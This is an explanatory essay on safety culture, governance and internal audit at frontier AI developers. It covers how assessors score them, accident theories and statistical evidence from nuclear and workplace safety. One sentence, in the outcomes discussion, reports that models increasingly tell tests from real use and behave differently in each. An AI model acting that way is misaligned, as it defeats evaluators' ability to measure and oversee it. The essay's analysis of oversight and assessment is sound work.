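# Safety culture and governance in AI companies: how they affect safety and why they are hard to measure

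## What assessors of AI developers try to measure

People outside the few companies that build the most capable AI models often need to know how safe each company is as a developer. A regulator may be deciding which company to examine first, for example, or a hospital may be choosing a supplier. Several organisations now publish assessments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives nine companies letter grades, and the non-profit SaferAI scores published safety policies in percentages. AI Lab Watch is a scorecard whose creator admitted in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* to not feeling "great about the numbers".

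Assessors of AI developers rely mostly on two kinds of evidence. They use procedural measures to score whether a company has a safety practice, such as testing a model before release, or whether it carries that practice out. They use outcome measures to score results (incidents, harm, or a model's behavior in safety tests). People in the company influence both, because they decide how hard to test and what to do about a worrying result.

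Research on accidents in other industries gives some reason to look at those people directly. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point out that accidents can happen in systems where every component works as specified. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) tests only one component, the model, and in their view good scores are necessary for safety but not sufficient. The hazards they list for AI work include constant rush and compliance for show, and a company could have either problem and still publish excellent test results.

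### Culture, climate, governance and risk management

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the phrase "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, and it spread before its meaning was settled. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), cited as INSAG-4. The definition is an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes" in organisations and individuals which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", safety issues at a nuclear plant get "the attention warranted by their significance". The agency's 2016 wording, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), no longer mentions nuclear plants and covers protection and safety in general.

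Read strictly, the definition sets a standard, implying that a company that usually puts its production schedule ahead of safety has no safety culture. Ireland's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Authority, by contrast, says in *Safety Culture* that every company has a safety culture, though some have a poor one. That usage suits assessors better because they also need a term that applies to bad companies. Safety culture here therefore means the shared values and habits that determine how much weight people in an organisation give to safety when it conflicts with other aims.

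The IAEA group also defined safety culture broadly, to include both the framework that managers set up (reporting lines, resources, training, audits) and the attitudes of staff working within it. It helps to separate the two when measuring safety culture, because an outsider cannot inspect attitudes the way they can inspect an organisation chart.

Safety climate is what staff say about the priority of safety at one moment, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The concept is older than safety culture. Dov Zohar introduced it in 1980 and, according to *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, defined it as a summary of the perceptions that employees share about their work environment. Later definitions added that it describes a particular moment. The perceptions that matter are about how safety ranks against productivity. According to *Safety Doesn't Happen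 by Accident*, employees work out which comes first from what managers reward, and they behave accordingly.

Researchers disagree about how safety climate relates to safety culture. *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety Culture Research* (Li, Goerlandt and colleagues, 2022) reports that some treat climate as one part of culture, while others hold that culture creates the conditions in which a climate appears. An assessor doesn't need to settle this. A climate survey measures climate on a given day and is meant to indicate the underlying culture, which lasts longer. Staff may answer positively in the month after a chief executive's speech about safety and quite differently in the month before a big launch.

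Governance is the formal arrangement of who decides, who may object to or stop a decision, and who checks. Internal risk management is a company's own work to find, rate, reduce and report risks. Writers on AI often treat one as part of the other. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts governance as one of four parts of risk management, along with identifying, analysing and mitigating risks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that professional auditors list the two separately. The distinction is worth keeping because a company can have an excellent risk team whose findings its chief executive is free to ignore.

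### A late test

A hypothetical case shows how the four differ. A developer has announced that its new model will launch on Thursday. The company's own policy requires it to run a dangerous-capability test first, in this case to check whether the model could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. On Monday, a tester finds a fault in the test set-up. Repairing it and rerunning the test will take eight days. The partial results look harmless, customers are waiting, and someone has to decide whether to go ahead with the launch.

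A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify and limit severe risks from its models. Companies began publishing these frameworks in 2023, and sixteen developers promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The European Union's AI Act and a Californian law, SB 53, increasingly require them. Many frameworks center on what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, under which the company applies stated safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous capability. In 2025 the testing organisation METR compared twelve of these policies, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives its counts. All twelve had some mechanism for accountability, nine had rules on how often to test, nine named conditions for halting deployment, and eight named conditions for halting development.

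Until a late test is finished, nobody can say whether the model has reached the threshold at which the developer's policy requires it to act. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers facing this kind of uncertainty in 2025 applied heightened safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. Another company could read an equally vague policy as permission to launch.

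Internal risk management identifies the problem. The risk team planned the test, noticed the fault, and now writes down what the company might be missing without the test result and what it could do: wait eight days, release the model only to vetted customers, or launch with stricter filters. Outsiders see a little of this afterwards. When developers release a new model, they commonly publish a system card, which describes how they trained and tested it. The card may well report that the company ran the biological test and what the result was, but unless it also gives dates, readers won't learn that the result arrived after the decision to launch.

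Governance determines who chooses among the options. The head of product might be able to approve a launch alone, or a safety committee might have to agree, though the chief executive can overrule it and the board hears about the matter a month later. Outsiders can see part of this because companies publish the names of their committees and some of the committees' powers. But even the formal rules can be unclear. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Even when a company publishes that a committee has a veto, outsiders cannot tell from that whether the committee has ever used it.

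Culture affects earlier and smaller decisions, such as whether the tester reports the fault within the hour or keeps quiet until Wednesday in the hope of catching up. It also affects whether the committee accepts eight days as a normal part of doing the job properly or asks whether anybody *really* expects a problem. Two companies with identical committees and vetoes can differ on both. The IAEA group included a similar situation in its self-assessment questions for nuclear operators. When a safety matter delays a plant's start-up, operators are to consider whether managers use the occasion to show staff that safety comes first.

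Aviation managers tend to resist this distinction. SKYbrary's *Safety Culture*, a reference page for the industry, says a typical first response is to ask why an organisation that already has a safety management system needs a safety culture as well. It answers that people do not always follow the system's rules, especially when they believe that moving traffic is the real priority. The page also describes culture as how an organisation behaves "when no one is watching", which is roughly why outsiders find it difficult to assess. If the launch is delayed, the company may announce a new date without giving a reason, and if it goes ahead and the test finds no problems the following week, there is no public record of the episode.

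Climate is what staff would say about all this if asked. If they were surveyed the following week, they would have a recent example of what happens when safety conflicts with a deadline. Their answers would be useful, although a single vivid event might bias them. Outsiders see such answers only if the company publishes its own survey or someone manages to survey the staff independently.

### Structure, process and outcome

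Suppose the company launched on the Thursday and the test later found no problems. Nobody was harmed, and judged by outcomes alone, the company looks the same as one that waited for the result.

Researchers on medical care faced the same problem decades ago, because a patient's recovery depends on more than the quality of treatment. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) sorted the ways of judging care into three categories, which people who assess organisations still use. Assessors can look at outcomes, such as recovery and survival; at process, meaning what the doctors did and whether a competent doctor would have done the same; or at structure, meaning the facilities, the qualifications of the staff and the administrative organisation.

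He thought outcomes remain "the ultimate validators" of quality, because hardly anyone disputes that survival matters. But many things besides care affect whether a patient survives, some outcomes take decades to appear, and an assessor cannot tell from a bad outcome alone where the fault lay. Judgements of process are less stable and less final, but they address more directly whether doctors are practising medicine properly. Information about structure is concrete and fairly easy to get, but the link from structure to process or outcome is often not well established.

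Most of this carries over to AI developers. Governance belongs under structure and internal risk management under process. Procedural measures can belong under either, since a written policy on testing is part of the structure and a test that someone has run is part of the process. Donabedian's doubt about structure applies to a safety committee with a veto as much as to a well-equipped operating theatre.

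Outcomes are harder to use for AI than for surgery. Safety frameworks address severe harms that everybody hopes never to see, so an assessor cannot count them. Lesser incidents can be counted, but Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* points out that a count means little without knowing how many times harm could have occurred. If reported harms double, the systems may have become worse, or people may only be using them more. The remaining option is to measure how models behave in safety tests, which is a weak outcome measure. It concerns the product, but test results only help predict what happens in the world, and Donabedian would have classed such an intermediate result as process. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to behave differently in the two.

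Culture has no separate category in this scheme. Donabedian's structure covers buildings, qualifications and administration, and attitudes do not fit well among them. Culture affects how well people carry out the process, and thereby the outcome. The IAEA group regarded culture as largely intangible and proposed to judge it by its tangible effects. It wrote that a plant's safety performance reflects its safety culture in the long term, and it listed figures such as unplanned shutdowns among the signs to watch. An assessor who follows that advice will look for culture in the same procedures and results that other lines of the scorecard already cover.

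### One number from many measures

A composite score is one number or grade that an assessor makes by weighting and adding several measures. The standard guide to making one is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission produced in 2008 with country rankings in mind. It recommends starting from a theory of what to measure, choosing indicators that fit the theory, converting them to a common scale, and then weighting and combining them. It describes the weights as "essentially value judgements", whatever method the assessor uses to set them. This includes equal weights, which express the judgement that every item is worth the same.

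An overall grade is attractive because few readers will work through several dozen separate indicators for nine companies. But when an assessor simply adds up weighted measures, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. A developer in which nobody has the power to postpone a launch could still earn a respectable grade from its published research and tidy documentation.

A measure is valid if it captures what it is named after, and reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it or another assessor applies it. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, ten assessors who count how often the words "safety culture" appear on a company's website will all get the same number, but they will learn almost nothing about the culture from it.

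Scoring culture and governance this way is difficult for two reasons. The first is that assessors cannot observe them well. Donabedian asked whether a reviewer who works from clinical records "is rating the record or the care provided", and he cited a study of Michigan hospitals in which interviews with the attending physicians changed the reviewers' verdict in 12.6 per cent of cases. Those reviewers had the hospitals' internal records, whereas assessors of AI developers rely heavily on what the companies choose to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75 per cent for "a strong risk culture" because its framework mentions embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. The statement may be true, but any company could write it. The IAEA group similarly expected that all nuclear operators, on hearing a description of good safety culture, would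 reply that they already do this.

According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, outside assurance of AI developers remains largely technical, and there is little sign that it covers governance or companies' compliance with their own frameworks. Independent checks inside the companies do not yet fill this gap.

The other difficulty is double counting, which gives one underlying fact more weight than intended because several measures in a composite score reflect it. If a company postpones its launch for the late test, finds a real problem and repairs the model, an assessor might credit it once for a culture that tolerates delay, again for completing the test, and a third time for a model that behaves well. Whether that is a mistake depends on what each measure is meant to capture. The European Commission handbook gives an example from an index of firms'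 readiness for electronic business, where the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The handbook leaves open whether the two shares reflect one fact or two.

Dropping culture from the scorecard would remove the overlap, but it would also remove the only item that might distinguish a company that waited for its test from one that launched without waiting and was lucky.

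## Theory: how culture and governance are supposed to make a developer safer

If culture and governance make a developer safer, they do so only through the staff who test the model, report on it and decide when to release it. Writers on AI have taken their theories of how this happens mostly from corporate governance and from research on accidents in other industries. Five routes recur in their work, and all of them appear in the hypothetical case of the safety test that needed eight more days.

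### Five routes from the company to the model

A company's earliest decisions about safety concern money, staff and time. The fault in the test would hardly have mattered if the testers had started two weeks sooner. Kroll and colleagues observe that projects running late often make up the time by cutting their safety margins. Spending more at that stage does not always help, because adding programmers to a project can slow it down. If engineers are promoted for releasing products, a company can spend generously on safety research without ever letting it delay a release.

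Bad news then has to reach somebody who can act on it. If a warning must pass through four people to reach the chief executive, and each passes it on 80 per cent of the time, it arrives only 41 per cent of the time, even though nobody is especially secretive. Even a warning that arrives may have the wrong effect. Kroll and colleagues report that when a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates threatened its bond holdings, the risk department changed the assumptions in its model. The bank later collapsed.

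Somebody must also be able to stop the launch. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to raise a concern does little unless the company has agreed beforehand to treat that kind of concern as decisive. Otherwise staff have to argue each case from scratch, usually close to a deadline. Their example of such an agreement is the error budget, used by engineers who keep large websites running. These engineers and their managers decide in advance how much downtime a service may have, and if the service exceeds that limit, they delay new features. Managers can often override the rule, but they have to accept a formal review afterwards.

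The if-then commitments in safety frameworks work on a similar principle, but companies have less incentive to keep them. A website outage costs its owner money immediately, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Kroll and colleagues think outside forces such as regulation have to bind a company when safety conflicts with its interests.

A developer can also follow a procedure without becoming any safer. The developer in the example could run the biological test on Wednesday with the known fault, record that it had tested the model, and launch on time in full compliance with its policy. Kroll and colleagues argue that documents help only when staff use them to work through design choices and release decisions. They borrow the phrase "expensive but meaningless rituals" to describe what happens otherwise. Dissent can also become a ritual. In experiments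 where one member of a group plays devil's advocate, the objections have little effect if the others see them as part of the procedure.

Procedures sometimes don't fit the situation. For example, a policy that requires a test before launch may not cover what to do when half the results are in and look harmless. *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009), a review of research on safety culture, found it well documented that organisations recover from near disasters because workers break the rules and improvise. Pilots' training even covers when to break protocol. AI developers face unfamiliar situations whenever a model gains a new ability, so improvisation may matter more for them than for an industry that has run the same equipment for decades.

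The routes depend on one another, so a company's weakest route limits what the others can achieve. A safety committee cannot veto a launch over a fault that nobody has reported, and a tester who expects the committee to do nothing has little reason to report a fault.

### Owners, challengers and auditors

Companies in finance and several other industries assign these jobs with a scheme called the three lines of defence, which became popular after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI developers could use it. The first line is the people whose work creates a risk, such as the research lead in charge of a new model, and they are responsible for managing it. The second line is the risk, legal and compliance teams, which support and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks everyone else's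 work and reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers it checks.

In the example of the late test, the research lead would be accountable for the model's risks, and the risk team would dispute whether partial results justified a launch. Internal auditors would probably come in months later. They might check a sample of launches against the company's testing policy and tell the board how many had gone ahead without a finished test.

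Schuett connects the lines to the top of the company through a risk committee of the board and a chief risk officer, the executive who answers for the whole risk process. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also has a body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint directors. A company can have any of these arrangements and still suffer the particular failure it is meant to prevent.

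| Arrangement | Failure it should prevent | How it can be hollow |
|---|---|---|
| Research and product leads own the risks of their work | Nobody is responsible for a risk, or two teams each assume the other has it | Their rewards depend on releasing the product |
| Risk, legal and compliance teams challenge them | Owners judge their own work | They see only what the owners show them, or lack the expertise to argue |
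| Internal audit | Practices look good on paper and fail in use | Auditors side with management or arrive too late |
| Chief risk officer | Responsibility is scattered and no senior person answers for it | The officer can advise on a launch but cannot delay it |
| Board risk committee | Directors do not examine risk closely | Part-time directors depend on what executives tell them |
| Trust outside the board | Directors answer only to investors | Trustees can choose directors but know little of daily work, or shareholders can rewrite the arrangement |

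Critics in banking raised several of these weaknesses, and Schuett collects their objections. One is that the scheme gives false comfort, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett takes the objections seriously but thinks the scheme can still work if a company implements it well.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the scheme reduces risk, although it is popular. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the scheme said their organisation followed it. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. A survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit. But an audit might reassure managers even if the risk had not fallen.

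Experts on AI nevertheless wanted developers to adopt these structures. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, sent to 92 experts in the spring of 2023. Fifty-one replied, about half of them from leading AI companies. They rated 50 practices on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A board risk committee and a chief risk officer each averaged 1.4 and an internal audit team 1.3, compared with 1.9 for testing models for dangerous capabilities. Enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risks, averaged only 1.0, and a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" about it.

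At the time, Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that the companies had a risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team of the kind they had in mind. Large technology firms did have internal auditors, as Schuett had noted a few months earlier, but the auditors often neglected the risks AI poses to society. The ratings record what experts favoured, and Schuett and colleagues suspected that the survey's abstract wording made it easy to agree. Experts did not have to say, for instance, whether the chief risk officer should be able to overrule the head of product.

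Since then, internal audit has received the most detailed attention. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that internal audit could give boards a more accurate picture of risk and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also warned that it adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise ineffective practices.

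*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes the choices a company would have to make. Auditors can examine the model itself, the technical systems around it, or governance, which includes release gates and the power to override them. Findings about a model go out of date quickly, since major releases come roughly every 110 days, while findings about governance last longer and cost less to obtain. The company also has to choose what its auditors may see. They could learn from organisation charts who holds a veto, but they would need staff interviews and incident records to learn whether anyone has used it.

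### Arrangements without care

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, argued in 2023 that most safety measures turn into box-ticking where people do not care about safety. His examples are fraudulent companies that undergo audits and carmakers that cheat on emissions tests. He thinks audits, standards and risk analysis help people who do care about safety do the job well. On this view, attitudes come first because they determine whether staff follow a procedure in substance.

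Manheim also explained why AI companies are unlikely to develop such attitudes the way other industries did. A safety culture usually requires agreement about the risks, and people who work on AI disagree about them. It also helps if the danger is close, as it is for a pilot aboard an aircraft, but most AI risks are rare or lie in the future, and they mainly threaten people other than the developers. Other industries maintain their safety cultures through routines such as checklists and drills. These suit hazards that staff already know, but many AI risks do not fit a checklist.

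The AI industry's origins make a safety culture harder to build. According to Manheim, AI companies took their norms partly from academia, where work circulates openly and few researchers consider the risks of what they do, and partly from start-ups, which prize speed. Cultures are hard to change once formed, and he saw companies making little effort to hire people who cared about safety culture. He also did not think they put safety ahead of profit the way airlines, hospitals and nuclear operators do, where a safety problem stops all operations.

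Some of this is out of date, because leading developers now test for dangerous capabilities before major releases, which gives their staff at least one safety routine to practise. The comparison also makes the other industries look better than they are. In aviation, for example, Kroll and colleagues report that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities on the 737 MAX.

The point about caring is harder to dismiss, but governance probably also affects how much employees care, since they respond to what managers reward. If a safety committee delays a lucrative launch and its members keep their jobs, other staff may start to take the committee seriously. Manheim himself thought audits could be useful before a company has a safety culture, because they could make the lack of one widely known.

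### Theories of accidents

The psychologist James Reason put more weight on weaknesses that an organisation builds up long before anything goes wrong. In his best-known image, which *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* examines, safeguards are slices of Swiss cheese and an accident needs a path through the holes. Some holes are active failures, meaning errors or violations by frontline staff. Others are latent failures, which come from managers and designers. If the tester keeps quiet until Wednesday, that would be an active failure, and a launch schedule fixed months earlier with no time to deal with a test that goes wrong would be a latent one.

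Kroll and colleagues object that the image treats failures as random. To see why this matters, suppose that three safeguards each miss a dangerous fault one time in ten. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss the same fault one time in a thousand. Now suppose that in one month out of ten, pressure to launch makes everybody careless, and each safeguard misses half the faults. One fault in eight then gets past all three that month, and the average over the ten months rises from one fault in a thousand to about 13. Shortage of time and fear of bad news can weaken every safeguard at once, so a company with many safeguards may have less protection than their number suggests.

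*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies Reason's idea to AI companies. It recommends that auditors ask whether a company's culture "actively seeks out" such hidden weaknesses before they cause incidents, as well as whether safety policies exist. It also describes a progression of safety cultures from "pathological", where people deny problems and blame each other, to "generative", which it equates with high reliability.

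That last term comes from researchers who studied organisations that run dangerous technology and seemed to have very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. According to Silbey, they credit backup systems, extensive training and a readiness to let people on the spot make decisions. They also describe staff who are preoccupied with failure, distrust simple explanations and pay attention to small irregularities. This is the most hopeful of the accident theories, and it deals most fully with whether bad news gets passed on and how people act when no procedure fits. Kroll and colleagues recommend the premortem in the same spirit. A team imagines that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons, which lets people voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal.

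However, the theory is hard to test. Silbey reports that its supporters first called for organisations to work without trial and error, but later considered it essential. When an organisation with the recommended features still had an accident, supporters blamed poor management or changed the criteria.

Scott Sagan tested the theory on the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion and so looked like a model of reliability. Silbey writes that the declassified records Sagan obtained showed repeated near misses and no sign that senior officers had learned from them. Rivalry between military services and fear of publicity kept information hidden. Backups also created risks. The air force kept armed bombers flying so that the country could always retaliate, and in 1968 one crashed in Greenland with four nuclear weapons aboard. The conventional explosives in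 all four went off, but there was no nuclear detonation because the designers had built the bombs to withstand a crash.

Sagan's evidence is a reason to be wary of judging an AI developer by its record. AI companies also compete with one another and guard their secrets, and a lack of disasters would be weak evidence that warnings get through. The Greenland crash fits neither side of the argument about culture well, because the safeguard that held was engineered.

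The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose view Sagan's work supports, thought that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try. Silbey explains that he meant systems that are both complex, so that their parts interact in ways operators cannot fully see, and tightly coupled, so that one step follows another with little slack and few alternatives. Small failures are inevitable in any system, but in these systems they can combine and spread before anyone understands what is happening.

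AI development may not fit this description. A launch that can be delayed by eight days has slack, even if competition makes the date feel fixed. Some deployed software fits it better. Kroll and colleagues recall a faulty update to one security product that crashed a large share of the world's computers. They also point out that big websites run very reliably even though they are complex and constantly changing. But the engineers who run those sites plan for an acceptable amount of failure, and no amount would be acceptable if the failures were biological attacks.

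If Perrow is right about deployed AI, good communication and careful testing would reduce accidents without ruling out the worst ones. The power to stop a launch would still be valuable, because a company can choose not to release a system at all. It can also build in slack, for example by releasing a model to a few customers first.

### Power and blame

Silbey herself criticises talk of culture for obscuring who has power in an organisation. She found that the literature promoting safety culture hardly ever mentions conflicting interests or inequality. Much of it measures culture through the attitudes of individuals, often those with the least authority, who then become responsible for safety. For instance, after a fatal refinery explosion in 2005, BP named worker fatigue as a root cause, while an independent panel traced the fatigue to management's reliance on routine overtime.

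An inquiry into the company's culture after the Thursday launch might likewise fault the tester who stayed silent. An inquiry that followed Silbey's approach would ask who set the date, who stood to gain from meeting it and whether anyone senior would have believed the tester. She notes that junior staff often hold critical information but cannot persuade their superiors to take it seriously. Among the causal routes, her criticism applies most to budgets and the power to stop a launch, because people near the bottom of a company control neither.

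This criticism is less damaging to an assessment that examines governance and culture separately. The panel on the BP explosion used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times and still held the board responsible. Silbey accepts that talk of culture need not put the blame on junior workers. She also suggests that competing centres of power can make an organisation safer, which is a reason to value a risk team that sometimes fights with the product team.

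Senior AI researchers are also in a stronger position than refinery workers because companies compete fiercely for them. Kroll and colleagues say that leading experts do change employers over how seriously a firm takes safety. That gives them some influence over managers even without a formal veto, although a contractor or junior tester may have none.

### Problems that care cannot solve

Some of what developers need for safety does not yet exist. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list what remains unresolved for the most capable models at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. They find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to the pace of technological change. They also find that some emerging safety practices fit poorly with established risk management or may undermine it.

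Ziosi and colleagues sort problems into three kinds: scientists lack agreement, AI practice conflicts with established frameworks, or people agree on what to do but fail to do it. Culture and governance can help most with the third kind. Even a company with an excellent culture cannot look up the right threshold for a dangerous capability if researchers have not settled how to measure that capability. The review leaves out risk governance to keep its scope manageable, so it does not show how much of the total risk better-run companies could remove.

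Technical uncertainty limits how much each route can improve safety. A bigger budget buys more tests, but they may not predict what a model will do in use. The tester can report every fault promptly and still miss a danger that no existing test detects. The safety committee may wait the full eight days and receive a result that two competent experts interpret differently. It must then decide how much doubt to accept before a launch, and its members' values affect that decision more than they would if the result were clear.

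## Statistical studies: does safety culture predict safety in other industries?

Researchers have tested whether workplaces in older industries have fewer safety problems when their safety culture is better. They usually survey staff at many workplaces, average the answers for each workplace, and compare the averages with records of accidents or faults. The result is a correlation between −1 and 1, and in these studies a negative correlation means that workplaces with better survey scores had fewer problems. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in problems that the scores can account for, so with a correlation of −0.3 they account for 9 per cent.

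### Survey scores and safety records

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a survey from the summer of 2010 that covered 63 sites, or 97 per cent of the nuclear plants then operating in the United States. The survey went to a random sample of about 100 people at each site. Just under half responded, which left an average of 46 usable responses per site. Staff said how far they agreed with 110 statements, such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", and the researchers analysed 60 of these.

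Morrow and colleagues then compared each site's average score with eleven measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The measures came from the national regulator and the industry's safety body, where the three researchers worked. An asterisk in the table marks a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that one at least as strong would occur less than one time in twenty if the score and the measure were unrelated.

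| Measure (lower is better) | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety concerns that staff took to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that point to a wider weakness | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Of these, findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Of these, findings about spotting and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
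| Unresolved themes running through several findings | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Rate of events due to human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Rate of accidents to staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Six results were significant in 2010 and seven in 2011. Chance alone would produce about one significant result among 22, so it is unlikely to explain thirteen. However, the measures overlap. The total number of inspection findings is the sum of the two kinds listed below it, so those three rows do not count as three separate results. Only unplanned shutdowns, findings about spotting and fixing problems, and chemical impurities had significant results in both years. Some correlations also changed between years. Staff opinions of their training had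 a correlation of −0.46 with unplanned shutdowns in 2010 but only −0.09 in 2011.

Most other evidence comes from surveys of safety climate and concerns injuries to workers. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 90 earlier studies. Among individual workers, the correlation between a person's view of the safety climate and that person's accidents was −0.14, which accounts for only 2 per cent of the differences in accidents. Among groups of workers, using the average view in each, it was −0.39, which accounts for 15 per cent. These figures are corrected for imprecise measurement; the uncorrected correlations were −0.11 and −0.34.

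Opinions that a whole group shares probably reflect something real about the workplace, whereas one person's opinion also reflects temperament. Averaging over a group also reduces the effect of luck, which largely determines which workers have accidents because accidents are so rare for any one worker.

Assessors of AI developers need to compare whole organisations. At that level the correlation was also −0.39, based on six samples with 190 organisations. If both measures followed a bell curve, the organisation with the better climate would have fewer accidents in about 63 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This is useful, but it would be a weak basis for ranking two particular companies.

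Later researchers have tended to treat the link as settled. He et al. (2019), in *How it safety climate formed*, call safety climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes, but they support this by citing older reviews, including the one by Christian and colleagues.

### Which comes first

Many studies that claimed to show the effect of safety climate on injuries had counted injuries from before the survey. Workers who have just seen a colleague get hurt may well doubt their managers' commitment to safety, in which case the injury has changed the climate. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated the studies by whether they measured climate or injuries first.

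In ten samples with 251 groups, injuries predicted a group's later safety climate with a correlation of −0.29. In eleven samples with about 450 groups, climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of −0.24. Beus and colleagues call the difference very small, and the margins of error overlap widely. An earlier review by Clarke found a stronger correlation when the survey came before the injuries (−0.33) than when it came after them (−0.22), but it mixed studies of individuals with studies of groups. The evidence is consistent with climate and injuries each influencing the other, but nobody can yet say which influence is stronger.

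The correlation also varies widely around the average. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between climate and later injuries could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, depending on the setting, so in some workplaces a good climate may predict nothing. The most dependable predictor among the parts of climate was whether workers thought managers were committed to safety, which had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries. Workers' views of the safety procedures had a correlation of 0.19, meaning that better views went with more injuries. That figure comes from four samples and could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support judging safety from procedures alone.

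Putting the survey first does not fully solve the problem of cause and effect. Ageing equipment could have caused several shutdowns at a nuclear plant in spring 2010, lowering morale before the June survey, and then caused more shutdowns in 2011. The survey would appear to predict the 2011 shutdowns even if culture had contributed to neither set. Morrow and colleagues did not adjust for a plant's earlier performance, and they say that correlations with a single survey cannot establish a cause.

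Dangerous work can also cause both low scores on safety climate surveys and injuries. Beus and colleagues found that, of the questionnaires that asked about things other than safety climate, half asked how risky the job itself was. Such questions inflate the correlation between scores and injuries, because roofers will report more danger than clerks and get hurt more often regardless of management.

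Studies that follow the same workplaces for years deal with these problems better, but they are rare, making up only 12 of the 90 studies that Christian and colleagues pooled. In a five-year study described by Morrow and colleagues, Neal and Griffin found that a good climate made workers more motivated to act safely, that this motivation led to safer behaviour, and that safer behaviour predicted fewer accidents the following year. Climate itself did not predict accidents the following year, which Neal and Griffin attribute to climate being too many steps removed from accidents.

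Christian and colleagues found much the same when they modelled the whole chain from safety climate to safe behaviour to accidents for individual workers. The effect of climate on safe behaviour was 0.33, and the effect of safe behaviour on accidents was −0.31. Multiplying the two gives an effect of only −0.10 for climate on accidents. Climate can therefore have a real influence on accidents that is hard to detect in accident data, which is a reason to measure staff behaviour as well.

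### Who reports the problems

In many of these studies, the same workers reported both the safety climate and their own accidents. A worker who is fed up with their employer may answer both sets of questions negatively, which would produce a correlation even if climate had no effect. In the comparisons of individuals by Christian and colleagues, workers themselves provided 92 per cent of the measures of safety.

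Christian and colleagues tested for this bias by separately analyzing studies that used medical or official accident records. For groups, the correlation was −0.42 with these records and −0.21 with workers' own reports, whereas the bias would have made the second correlation stronger than the first. Only two samples used workers' own reports, so the difference between the correlations means little, but the link does not depend on the same people reporting both safety culture and accidents.

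Official records may also undercount injuries. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that workers fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear punishment or losing a bonus. If underreporting is more common where the safety climate is bad, the worst workplaces will look safer than they are, and the true link between climate and safety will be stronger than the measured one. Similarly, an AI company whose staff report every incident may look less safe than one whose staff have learned not to report them.

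The nuclear study used outcome data from outside the survey, but some of those outcomes were partly judgements about culture. When inspectors find a fault, they can label it a sign of a wider weakness at the plant, and the regulator links these labels to safety culture. A correlation between survey scores and labelled findings therefore shows in part that staff and inspectors hold similar opinions of a plant. This is good evidence that the survey measures something real, but weaker evidence that culture makes reactors safer.

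The concerns that staff took to the regulator have a similar problem. They were more common at sites where staff saw less of a questioning attitude among their colleagues (−0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011), but both measures could reflect the same dissatisfaction. Unplanned shutdowns and chemical impurities are better tests because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the culture.

### From small injuries to disasters

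None of these studies measured disasters. Morrow and colleagues explain that accidents at nuclear plants are extremely rare, so the industry tracks less serious events that happen more often. Engineers would have to determine whether those events foreshadow a meltdown, because a survey of 63 plants that did not melt down cannot show this.

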